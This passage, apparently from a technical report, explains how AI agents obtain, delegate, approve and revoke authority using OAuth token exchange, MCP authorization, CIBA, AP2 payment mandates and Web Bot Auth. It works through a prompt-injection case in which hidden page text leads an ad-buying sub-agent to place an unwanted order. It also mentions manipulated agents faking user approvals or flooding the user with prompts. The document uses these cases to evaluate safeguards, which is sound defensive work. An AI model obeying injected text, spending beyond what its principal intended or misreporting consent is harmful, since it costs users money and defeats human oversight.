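The subject token represents the person on whose behalf the sub-agent is asking, and the actor token represents the program that will act. Only the first three parameters are mandatory, but a request with an actor token must also give that token's type. A client can use `audience`, a logical name for the target service, with or instead of `resource`.

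The authorization server validates both tokens and applies its own policy. If it approves the request, it returns the new token, the token's type, how to use it (for example, as a bearer token) and usually its lifetime in seconds. If the granted scope differs from the one requested, the response must include the granted scope.

The new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the token has Ana as its subject and no actor, so the budget service can't tell the sub-agent from Ana. In delegation, the token identifies both Ana and the sub-agent, so the budget service can tell that the sub-agent is acting for her. In the RFC's worked example, a request without an actor token can only produce impersonation. Including an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because under the RFC the authorization server decides which to issue.

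That setting affects oversight. With impersonation, the budget service's log records Ana as having reserved 1,900 euros, much as if she had given the agent her password.

### The chain of actors

RFC 8693 records delegation in the `act` (actor) claim. If example.com's authorization server uses it, the sub-agent's new token could decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
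  "aud": "https://budget.example.com",
  "scope": "budget:reserve",
  "exp": 1793801100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/marketing/ad-buyer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.com/marketing/campaign-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, the ad-buying sub-agent. The campaign agent, which acted before it, is nested inside. If the budget service later exchanged this token for another, the service's identifier would go on the outside and the two agents would move one level deeper, so the innermost entry is always the earliest actor.

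The budget service may not use the campaign agent's entry to decide whether to allow the reservation, because earlier actors are "informational only" under the RFC. A recipient must base access control only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor.

Suppose a task passes through ten agents before reaching example.com, which learns that the third was compromised. It can see the third agent in the token, but the RFC forbids it to refuse the request for that reason. It could refuse the tenth agent, which may have done nothing wrong, or depend on the authorization server to stop issuing tokens for that chain. A likely reason for the rule is that the recipient has no independent evidence about earlier actors, because the authorization server signs the whole token and the agents don't sign their own entries. The nested entries are therefore useful to an investigator if every authorization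 server along the way copied them faithfully.

RFC 8693 permits nested actors, but servers needn't copy them. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain of actors across several exchanges. The draft proposes six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. It is an individual draft of June 2026, and no IETF working group had adopted that version.

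Drafts also differ on which field should identify the agent. Ana's original token identifies the campaign agent in `client_id` and has no `act` claim, so the authorization server had to move the identifier into the nested entry above. The AIMS draft also puts the agent's identity in `client_id`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual draft, would use `client_id` only for the registered client and `act` for whoever is exercising the authority. The two can differ, for instance when one registered product runs many agents. A service written for one convention could check the wrong field and fail to detect that an agent was involved.

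### Do the two input tokens belong together?

RFC 8693 requires the authorization server to validate the subject token and the actor token, each by the rules for its type, but has no general requirement to check that the two belong together.

Another program at example.com, such as a reporting tool, could find Ana's token in a log file. It could then send that token and its own identity token to the authorization server and request a token for the budget service. Both tokens are valid, so a server that checks nothing else could issue a new token identifying the reporting tool as acting for Ana, even though she never chose that tool.

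The RFC offers an optional remedy, the `may_act` claim. When the authorization server issues Ana's first token, it can add a statement of who may act for her:

```
"may_act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/marketing/ad-buyer"
}
```

During the exchange, the server compares this identifier with the one in the actor token, and the reporting tool's identifier doesn't match. Jones and colleagues use matching identifiers in their delegation example, but they don't require servers to issue the claim or act on it.

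`may_act` suits a fixed arrangement better than an agent that picks its helpers while running. When Ana approves the task, the authorization server would have to identify the particular sub-agent to which the campaign agent will hand the purchase. Otherwise, the server needs its own policy on which programs may act for whom. It also needs to authenticate the program making the request. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for others.

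### Transaction tokens inside one company

The budget service may consist of several small programs. One checks the spending limit, another writes to the ledger and a third notifies the finance department. If they pass the access token to one another, copies may end up in log files and crash reports. Someone who found a copy before it expired could use it to reserve a different amount.

Transaction tokens are meant for this situation. The budget service exchanges the access token it received for a transaction token, which its internal programs pass along instead. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the issuer adds the circumstances of the call (such as the caller's network address), the details of the transaction and a unique transaction identifier. In Ana's case the details would include the 1,900 euros. The token is short-lived and can't be used as an access token, for another transaction,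 or with a changed amount.

The last protection works only if the ledger program compares the amount in the request with the amount in the token. A program that checks only the signature would accept a request for 19,000 euros with a token for 1,900.

Transaction tokens began as a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group. In April 2026, McGuinness's draft still gave no RFC number for them, though it gave numbers for the other token formats it covers.

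### Crossing to the advertising platform

The advertising platform belongs to another company and has its own authorization server. Its ordering service has no reason to accept tokens from example.com. Kasselman and colleagues recommend identity chaining for such calls:

1. The sub-agent sends its current token to example.com's authorization server. Using token exchange, it asks for an authorization grant, a signed JWT addressed to the platform's authorization server.
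2. The sub-agent presents the grant to the platform's authorization server.
3. That server checks the signature and its own policy on example.com, then issues an access token for the ordering service.
4. The sub-agent sends the order with the new token.

The ordering service only has to trust its own company's authorization server. The two companies still need an agreement and the keys of each other's authorization servers, but they can arrange this once instead of for every agent and service.

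Identity chaining, which also began as an OAuth working-group draft, starts from an access token or a transaction token. A more specialised version, the IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026), or ID-JAG, starts from Ana's login. Some people call this method Cross-App Access. When Ana signs in through example.com's identity provider, the provider issues an identity assertion, a signed statement of who she is. An application presents this assertion to the identity provider, receives a grant and exchanges it for an access token at the other company, so Ana doesn't have to log in again. Version 04 of the working group's draft dates from 21 May 2026.

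ID-JAG works only if the platform's authorization server already trusts example.com's identity provider for single sign-on (one company login that works at many services), which is common when a company buys business software for its staff. ID-JAG may also not suit Ana's example, because she logged in through the campaign agent and the sub-agent may never have received her identity assertion. The sub-agent does have an access token, so general identity chaining fits better.

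How much the platform learns about the people and agents behind the order depends on what the authorization servers copy into the grant and the final token. Kasselman and colleagues say cross-domain exchanges must disclose only the information the target needs. RFC 8693 likewise suggests that the subject may sometimes be a pseudonym. If the platform sees only "user 7731" and the ad-buying sub-agent, it can apply limits to that user, but only example.com can connect the number to Ana. This protects her privacy, but an audit across the two companies then depends on example.com's records.

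### How MCP uses OAuth

Many agents will encounter OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits. Automated builds can inflate download counts, but the protocol is clearly widespread.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July revision, makes authorization optional. A tool server that offers it over the web should use OAuth. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through local input and output should instead get its credentials from its environment, for example from settings on that computer.

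An agent can find the right authorization server while it is running. If the sub-agent calls the platform's "create campaign" tool without a token, the platform's server rejects the call and returns the address of a document that lists its authorization server. The sub-agent looks up the authorization server's details, identifies itself and starts the authorization-code flow. Its identifier can be a web address where its developer has published a description of it. Using a web address this way is replacing dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself on the spot and receives an identifier. MCP keeps the older method only for compatibility.

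Under these rules, the agent's request must name the MCP server it wants to use, and that server must reject any token not issued for it. The agent must stop if the authorization server doesn't support PKCE. If the authorization response includes the issuer's name, the agent must compare it with the name it expected. Otherwise, a malicious authorization server could trick the agent into sending it an authorization code issued by an honest server. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorization in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them.

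Every request carries an access token as a bearer token, so the rules recommend short lifetimes to limit the damage from theft. The base rules don't require proof of possession.

Companies can also remove the need for each employee to approve access individually. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, lets an organisation assign MCP servers through its identity provider, so that they are ready when an employee first logs in. The extension relies on ID-JAG, according to a developer's blog post, rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). With this extension, a token with Ana as its subject shows whose access the agent is using, but an administrator may have approved that access instead of Ana.

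### Why a server must not pass on the token it receives

The platform's MCP server probably has to call other services, such as a payments service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from forwarding the sub-agent's token to the payments service and requires it to use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

If the payments service accepted forwarded tokens that were issued for the MCP server, anyone who obtained such a token could skip that server and call the payments service directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists rate limits, request validation and traffic monitoring among the controls this would bypass. It also warns of damage to the audit trail, since the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart when they bring tokens issued for another service.

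Forwarding a token also gives every recipient more power than it needs. Suppose the sub-agent asks an outside tool to compare advertising prices and includes its token for the platform. The price tool, or an attacker who has broken into it, could then use the token to buy advertising. For this reason, Kasselman and colleagues call it an anti-pattern for tools to forward tokens.

Even with a separate token, a server in the middle can still be open to a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker gets a program with legitimate access to use that access for the attacker's purposes. For example, an MCP server may use one fixed client ID at a third-party service for all the agents it serves. If Ana has already approved that client ID, the third party may not ask her again when an attacker's newly registered agent starts a login in her name. MCP therefore requires such a server to get the user's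 consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards the login.

### What MCP servers do in practice

The figures that IAMDevBox repeated, 53% for static keys and 8.5% for OAuth, come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). That report is mainly about the credentials MCP servers use to reach other services, such as a GitHub account or a database. The figures don't measure how servers authenticate agents.

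Skverer's method also leaves much room for error. He collected 5,205 code repositories and had a language model read their README files. The model judged that about 30% were not real MCP servers, which leaves roughly 3,600. It labeled the credential type "unknown" for 26.4%. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells products for managing such credentials. His finding that long-lived keys are common is plausible, but the 8.5% figure does not measure how many MCP servers follow the protocol's OAuth rules.

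A newer study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is much closer to that question. It collected 28,715 possible servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

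| How the server authenticates clients | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues looked at were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines find only servers that face the public internet, so the study doesn't cover those inside company networks.

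Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. However, the researchers had picked servers that offered this kind of registration, because they could test those without arranging access by hand. The 119 are therefore not a fair sample of all 2,428, and the result is weak evidence about servers that accept only pre-registered clients. Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 also acted as OAuth clients to other services, so chains of tokens are already common in this group.

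Smaller studies give different numbers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The figure for Zhou's much larger sample would be about 70%, and differences in how the teams selected servers probably explain much of the gap. *Exposed by Design* also reports that many of the static tokens behind the vulnerabilities it found were predictable or empty, and so gave no protection.

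Whether a server requires authentication also seems to depend on who hosts it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by the company Smithery allowed unauthenticated access, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts the same login system in front of every server, so individual developers don't have to set one up. The comparison is based on very few servers (the 35% appears to be seven), but it suggests that platform defaults could prevent more unauthenticated access than advice to developers.

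Old protocol versions are another obstacle. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 accessible MCP services in April, and 89.4% of them used the version from March 2025. According to Zhou and colleagues, servers did not have to check a token's audience until the next version, three months later. Some of these services may also support newer versions, since an MCP server generally answers with the version the caller proposes. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a server makes this check, which the ban on forwarding tokens depends on.

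### What a valid token leaves out

The scope `ads:buy` in Ana's token doesn't include her 2,000-euro limit or the sites where she wants to advertise. A scope is a string, and each service decides what its strings mean. The platform could define `ads:buy:max2000`, but it would need a new string for every amount. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension supports structured details such as an amount and a recipient, but both sides must agree on the fields. The *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*, from March 2026, list the lack of fine-grained access control and the loss of security context among the gaps in agent security.

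Combining requests can also make a token broader than intended. Under RFC 8693, a token with several scopes and several target services is valid for every scope at every service. If the sub-agent uses one request to ask for permission to read at one service and buy at another, it is asking to read and buy at both.

MCP's rules can widen an agent's authority further during a task. When a server doesn't specify which scopes a call requires, the agent should ask for all the scopes the server lists. The list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions. If the agent later needs more, it should request the new scopes together with the ones it had before. This spares Ana repeated approvals and keeps a long task running, but the agent may still be able to buy advertising when it only has a report left to read.

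One would expect an agent to pass on no more authority than it has. If Ana lets the campaign agent spend 2,000 euros, the sub-agent should be able to spend that much or less. Jones and colleagues mention that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, but they don't require it, and an authorization server with a careless policy could issue a broader token without violating the RFC. The new token can also last longer than the old one, as in the RFC's delegation example, where the issued token expires 59 minutes after the subject token it derives from.

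The budget service can't detect any of this from the token. An `act` entry identifies an actor and has no place for an expiry time or an audience. The top-level scope applies only to the final token. Even if the service had the earlier tokens, comparing their scopes could be difficult, because `ads:buy` and `budget:reserve` are permissions at different services and neither clearly includes the other. Someone must already have decided that permission to buy advertising includes permission to reserve money for it.

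At the company boundary, the platform's authorization server makes that decision again, using its own scopes. To tell whether each hop narrowed Ana's authority, an auditor would need both companies' records of every exchange and the policies each company had in force at the time.

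## How can a person approve an agent's action or withdraw its access?

Ana's access token records a permission that she gave before the ad-buying sub-agent had found anything to buy. Her company may want her to approve a large order once the sub-agent has a site and a price. The company also needs a way to stop the sub-agent if she changes her mind.

### Approving an order on a phone

Suppose example.com requires a person to confirm any order above 1,000 euros, and the sub-agent has found a package for 1,800. Ana is away from her desk and has only her phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a way to ask her, usually called CIBA. The program that needs approval contacts the authorization server directly, and the server contacts the person on a separate device:

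1. The sub-agent proves its identity to example.com's authorization server and sends a request. The request lists the permissions it wants and gives exactly one identifier for Ana, such as her email address.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a random request number with an expiry time. In the specification's example the number lasts for 120 seconds.
3. The server sends a prompt to Ana's phone. She proves who she is, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
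4. Meanwhile the sub-agent waits. It can ask the server for the result at intervals, every five seconds by default (poll mode), or the server can notify it when there is a result (ping mode) or send it the tokens directly (push mode).
5. If Ana approves, the sub-agent receives an access token and an ID token, a signed statement of who she is. If she refuses, it receives the error `access_denied`. If she doesn't answer in time, it has to start again with a new request.

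The request can include a "binding message", a short code that appears both on Ana's phone and on the screen where she started the transaction. This suits the uses Fernandez and colleagues had in mind, such as a shop terminal where the customer can compare the two codes. But an agent working in the background may have no screen on which Ana can check the code, and a code such as "W4SCT" doesn't describe the order.

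CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted prompts. The server can require a secret "user code", which the client must request from the person each time and may not store, so an agent working alone can't supply it. If the server doesn't require the code, a manipulated agent could send prompts repeatedly until Ana taps "approve" to make them stop, a form of the careless clicking that NIST warned about in August.

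The evidence available to prove the approval later depends on the options in use. The sub-agent can sign its request, which then shows what it asked for and when. In push mode, the server must put the request number and a hash of the access token into the signed ID token, so a stored copy of the ID token links Ana's approval to that specific access token. This is optional in the other two modes, and without it an auditor may have to rely on the server's own log to link the two.

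### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window, for example "Buy this package for 1,800 euros?" with two buttons. The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues says that such a click does not count as authorization by itself. The agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server before using a protected service, and the draft recommends CIBA as one way to do so.

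The rule makes sense because the agent controls the window. Only the agent's program registers the click, so the authorization server and the advertising platform would have to rely on the agent's report that Ana agreed. A faulty or manipulated agent could report a click that never happened, or show her 180 euros and place an order for 1,800. With CIBA, the authorization server asks Ana directly and issues the token only if she approves.

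Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA still fits approvals in the middle of a task poorly, because only the client can start the process, and say that more specification work may be needed. Often it is the service that detects that an action needs approval. If the budget service requires confirmation to reserve 1,800 euros, it can't use CIBA to prompt Ana. It has to refuse the request in a way the sub-agent can interpret, and the sub-agent then has to start a CIBA request, wait, and try again with the new token. If Ana is in a two-hour meeting, the request may expire several times, and the price may have changed by the time she answers.

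### Stating the amount and the recipient

A scope such as `ads:buy` can't tell Ana what she is approving. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a parameter called `authorization_details` for this purpose. It is RFC 9396, a Proposed Standard, and a client can use the parameter in a CIBA request as well as in the ordinary browser flow. For Ana's order it might look like this:

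```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "https://ads.example.net/types/order",
  "locations": ["https://ads.example.net/orders"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "site": "cycling-news.example",
  "amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "1800.00" }
}]
```

Only `type` is mandatory, and it determines which other fields the object may contain. The RFC defines a few general fields, including `locations` and `actions`, and the designer of each service adds the rest, which here are `site` and `amount`.

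The authorization server must present these requirements to Ana when it asks for her consent, so her phone can show the site and the price. It must also make the approved details available to the service that will enforce them, for example as a claim in the access token. The platform can then refuse an order for 1,900 euros or for a different site, if its software compares the order with the approved details.

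If a sub-agent lists several actions and several locations in one object, it requests every action at every location, as with scopes and services in a token exchange. Here the sub-agent can avoid requesting access it doesn't need by sending separate objects.

Lodderstedt and colleagues also provide no general way to tell whether one set of details would permit more than another, and scopes have the same problem. Each type of detail needs its own comparison rules so that example.com's server can decide whether Ana's earlier approval already covers a new request.

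A server must also reject any type it doesn't recognise. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual draft from June, proposes a way for agents to look up what a type requires. It would also standardise the error a service returns when the details are insufficient, which would help with the refuse-and-retry sequence above.

An amount in a token also applies to each order separately, not to their total. If the token lasts an hour and the sub-agent sends the same 1,800-euro order twice, both orders match the token's details. The platform has to record the first order to refuse the second.

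### Signed mandates for purchases

The more specialised Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", signed records of what a buyer authorised, which the seller and the payment companies check before a purchase goes through. Google developed AP2 and has given it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the announcement came on 28 April and that two new working groups will develop standards for agents' authentication and payments.

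AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the purchase from the payment. A checkout mandate authorizes a particular order and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorizes the payment for it and goes to the companies that handle the money. If Ana is present, the process runs as follows:

1. The sub-agent puts together an order, and the advertising platform signs a record of it, including the price.
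2. The sub-agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the platform's signed record, so neither works for a different order.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a page in a banking app, shows Ana the contents, checks her identity and signs the mandates once she agrees.
4. The provider of her payment card checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The platform compares the checkout mandate with its order and takes the payment. The platform and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with the hash of the mandate it answers.

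The trusted surface, which shows Ana the price, must be ordinary deterministic software with no language model, because AP2 treats any agent in the chain as a potential attacker.

If Ana will be away, she signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover merchants, items, the amount of one payment, a total budget and dates. The open mandates also contain the sub-agent's public key. When the sub-agent finds a suitable package, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key, and the platform and the payment companies check them against Ana's limits. If they can't tell whether an order satisfies a limit, the merchant or card provider can return an error that brings Ana back to approve the order herself.

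The mandates and receipts give investigators much better evidence than a line in the agent's log. But a mandate doesn't always contain Ana's own signature, because AP2 also allows a "trusted agent provider" to sign with its own key after asking her. That signature proves that the provider vouches for her consent, and someone who doubts it has to examine the provider's records.

Version 0.2 also doesn't cover one agent handing mandates to another, so Ana's sub-agent would have to obtain its mandates directly from her instead of inheriting them from the campaign agent. The documentation is also inconsistent about payment limits. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. Software that mixed up cents and whole currency units would get Ana's limit wrong by a factor of a hundred.

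### When an authorized purchase is the wrong one

All these mechanisms record what Ana permitted, which may differ from what she wanted. AP2's documentation promises "verifiable intent", but the sub-agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of her request. The trusted surface ensures that she sees what she is signing, but it can't detect a mismatch between the mandate and what she wanted, and she may not notice one either.

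Booth and colleagues ask which controls can limit the harm after a prompt injection has succeeded. Suppose Ana wants advertising on cycling sites and has allowed the sub-agent to spend 2,000 euros while she is away. Hidden text on a rates page, as in the earlier example, leads it to place an 1,800-euro order at an obscure site that sells space through the same platform. The loss depends on the safeguard in place:

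| Safeguard | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| The scope `ads:buy` alone | It goes through. Nothing in the token stops the sub-agent from spending more than 2,000 euros. |
| A 2,000-euro amount in the authorization details | It goes through. The total loss stays within 2,000 euros only if the platform adds up the orders. |
| An AP2 mandate with a 500-euro limit per payment and a 2,000-euro budget | It fails, but four orders of 500 euros could go through. |
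| An AP2 list of allowed merchants | It goes through, because the platform is the merchant for both sites. |
| An AP2 list of acceptable items, all on cycling sites | It fails. |
| Approval on Ana's phone, showing the site and the price | It fails if she notices the wrong site. |

The list of items gives the best protection in this case because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But Ana must know the acceptable packages in advance, and she may have wanted an agent so that she wouldn't have to look for them. She can set a budget without that knowledge, and it still caps the loss at 2,000 euros as long as someone keeps the running total, a task AP2 gives to whoever checks the mandate. Smaller payments don't lower the cap, but they may give Ana time to notice the first bad order before the fourth.

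If she disputes the charge, the records may weaken her case. The platform can produce a valid mandate, the order stayed within its limits, and neither the mandates nor the receipts contain the web page that the model read. AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

### How long does a cancelled token keep working?

Suppose Ana sees the bad order and cancels the campaign at noon. To end the sub-agent's access before its token expires, the authorization server has to revoke the token, which means marking it as invalid.

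RFC 7009 defines a standard OAuth request for revoking a token, but it is meant for a client that no longer needs its own token. Ana can't rely on a misbehaving sub-agent to send that request. She or an administrator needs a separate control at the authorization server, such as a page that lists her agents with a button to disconnect each one.

Even after a server revokes an agent's token, the platform that accepts the token may not be notified. The platform can check a self-contained token, such as a signed JWT, without contacting the server that issued it. Because the signature is still valid after revocation, a platform that checks tokens this way keeps accepting the token until it expires. For example, a 60-minute token revoked after 10 minutes can work for 50 more.

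Introspection avoids this because the authorization server's reply shows whether the token is still active. If the service checks the token at every call, the first call after revocation fails. But every call then requires the authorization server to be available, so some services reuse a reply for a short time. The table shows how long the sub-agent could still place orders after noon, assuming the server issues it no new tokens from then on.

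| Token | Last possible order | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained, 60 minutes, issued at 11:50 | 12:50 | 50 minutes |
| Self-contained, 5 minutes | 12:05 | At most 5 minutes |
| Checked at every call | 12:00 | The next call fails |
| Checked, with each answer reused for 1 minute | 12:01 | At most 1 minute |
| Self-contained, 60 minutes, obtained by token exchange at 11:59 | 12:59 | 59 minutes |

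If Ana is equally likely to cancel at any moment in a 5-minute token's life, the token stays usable for an average of two and a half minutes after she cancels. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and the table supports them, since a 5-minute limit works without any message to the platform. Short-lived tokens create more traffic, because an hour's work takes twelve tokens for each service instead of one. Once Ana cancels, the authorization server must also refuse to renew the tokens. If the sub-agent holds a refresh token, a longer-lived token for obtaining new access tokens without asking Ana, the server must cancel that too.

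RFC 8693 leaves it to each implementation whether revoking a token also cancels the tokens obtained in exchange for it. The sub-agent could therefore have exchanged its token a minute before noon and kept the new one for almost an hour.

Short lifetimes also conflict with tasks that involve waiting. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. But one example task in its documentation is to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take weeks. The buyer must either sign a mandate that stays usable for that long or come back to renew it.

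### Telling the other company

Introspection doesn't solve the problem between the two companies, because the platform accepts tokens from its own authorization server and checks them with that server. If Ana cancels at example.com, the platform's server will keep reporting the token as active until it receives notice of the cancellation.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to pass on such news. The platform subscribes to a stream of security events from example.com, which sends each event as a signed token. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events about access, such as the end of a session or a change in a user's risk level.

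Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a recipient react by reducing access, for example by ending the agent's session, discarding stored tokens or checking its rules again before allowing anything more. The recipient must stop using tokens and stored decisions that are no longer valid. However, the draft makes subscribing optional (participants "MAY" subscribe), so these duties don't apply to a platform that hasn't subscribed. The deadline for subscribers is "without undue delay", with no specific time limit.

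The event must also use an identifier the platform recognises. If the platform lists Ana only as "user 7731", an event with her email address may match nothing. Naming the wrong subject can cut off too much access. If Ana wants to cancel just one campaign, disabling her account would stop every agent that works for her, and disabling the sub-agent would stop it working for all her colleagues too.

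### Removing the agent's account

Revoking a token ends one grant of access, but the sub-agent may also have an account at the platform, with its own settings and permissions. A company with hundreds of connected services can't close such accounts by hand. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard format for creating, changing and removing accounts at other services. Companies mostly use it for staff accounts. When an employee leaves, the company's identity system sends each connected service a request to deactivate or delete that person's account.

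Booth and colleagues list SCIM as a potential way to do the same for agents, but note that it provides neither authentication nor authorization. SCIM's core standard has record types for users and groups but not for agents, so a company might have to register the sub-agent as if it were an employee. Internet-Drafts submitted in 2025 propose a separate record type for agents, which would make it easier to find and remove all of a company's agents without affecting people's accounts.

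SCIM suits agents that exist for months better than agents that exist for seconds, because each new agent would require a message to every service. Closing an account doesn't necessarily invalidate tokens already issued, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry may never look up the account. Deactivating an account is usually safer for auditing than deleting it, because the record remains available to explain old log entries.

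### What withdrawal leaves in place

If the sub-agent placed the 1,800-euro order at 11:58, revoking its access at noon doesn't undo the order. Someone has to cancel it at the platform, and that new action needs its own permission. In the payment example that Lodderstedt and colleagues use throughout their RFC, one grant covers starting a payment, checking its status and cancelling it. If example.com revokes a grant like that, the sub-agent can no longer place orders or cancel the bad one. Ana or a colleague then needs direct access to the platform to cancel it.

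Cancelling Ana's token also leaves the sub-agent's other credentials valid, and someone has to remember to revoke those too. They may include a workload certificate that is valid for another half hour, or a static API key that the platform issued before it supported OAuth. If the platform ignores example.com's signals, example.com can block the sub-agent's network connection or shut down the program, provided it runs the sub-agent itself. If it rents the sub-agent from a vendor, it may have to phone the vendor and wait for the tokens to expire.

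## How can an outside website tell whose agent is calling?

Identity chaining works between example.com and the advertising platform because the two companies have an agreement and hold each other's keys. The ad-buying sub-agent also visits websites that have no such arrangement with example.com. Suppose it opens the rates page of cycling-news.example to compare prices before buying. The site has no reason to trust example.com's authority, so neither the sub-agent's workload certificate nor an OAuth token from example.com would help the site identify whose agent is calling.

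### User-agent strings and IP addresses

Websites mostly recognise automated visitors by their IP address or their user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the program sending it. The sender can put any name in that string. Even an honest agent may have reason to leave its own name out, because many agents drive an ordinary browser such as Chromium, and some pages display properly only if the string names that browser.

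IP addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish lists of the addresses their agents use. But an agent on a rented cloud machine uses the cloud provider's addresses, and little connects those to the company renting the machine. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive, takes specialist knowledge to set up and may come with a bad reputation from earlier use (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*). Reverse DNS, which looks up the name registered for an address, also has operational problems, according to the IETF's notes of a July 2025 session. A secret shared with each site would be stronger evidence, but no operator can arrange one with every site its agent might visit.

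### Signing a request for the rates page

The WIMSE group uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) between workloads that can already get each other's keys. Web Bot Auth, from another IETF group, uses the same method and adds a way for a site to find the key of an agent it has never dealt with. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a "key directory" on its own domain, and each request includes the directory's location. Meunier of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites for their owners, and Major of Google wrote a Web Bot Auth draft.

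The group's charter, announced in *WG Action* (2025) by the IESG, the IETF's steering group, covers websites meant mainly for people, including visits by AI agents on a user's behalf. It excludes interfaces meant for software. In Ana's example, Web Bot Auth therefore covers the visit to the rates page but not the order that the sub-agent later places through the platform's ordering service. The charter also excludes proving who the end user is.

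The sub-agent's request to cycling-news.example could look like this, with line breaks added:

```
GET /advertising/rates HTTP/1.1
Host: cycling-news.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agents.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                       "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1793800800;
                 expires=1793800860;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";
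                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the domain that hosts the key directory. The parentheses in `Signature-Input` list the signed parts of the request, which are the method (`GET`), the site's host name (`@authority`), the path and the directory's location. After them come the times at which the signature was made and expires, here one minute apart, a hash of the public key (`keyid`), and a tag for the signature's purpose. The last line is the signature itself. On receiving the request, the site goes through these steps:

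1. It looks for a stored key that matches both the directory's location and the `keyid`. If it has none, it fetches the directory from a fixed path at agents.example.com over an encrypted connection.
2. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, using the method, its own host name, the path and the other listed items.
3. It checks the signature against that text with the public key. If someone had changed the path on the way, the check would fail.
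4. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.

Matching both items in step 1 prevents a simple impersonation. If the site searched by `keyid` alone, an attacker could publish a key on their own domain and visit once so that the site stored it. They could then sign a second request with the same key but give agents.example.com as the directory. The site would find the key in its store and attribute the visit to example.com. Example.com couldn't detect or stop this, because the site would never fetch its directory.

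A site can't verify a request if the directory is offline and the site has no stored copy of it. In that case, Meunier and Major want the site to treat the request as "unverified" rather than "invalid" and fall back on its usual methods for handling automated visitors.

A verified request proves only that someone holding a key published at agents.example.com signed it. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. An operator with a bad record can abandon its domain and start again on another. The site can log, limit or block agents.example.com much as it now does with an IP address, but with better evidence that it is acting against the right party.

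### Replay and stolen keys

The sub-agent's signature covers more than the protocol requires, which is only the host name (or the full address of the page) and the directory's location. If a signature covers only the host name, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature at the same site for any page, method or content until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, which is a long time because the signature is effectively a bearer token in that case. Someone who stole the sub-agent's signature could only use it to fetch the rates page again within the minute.

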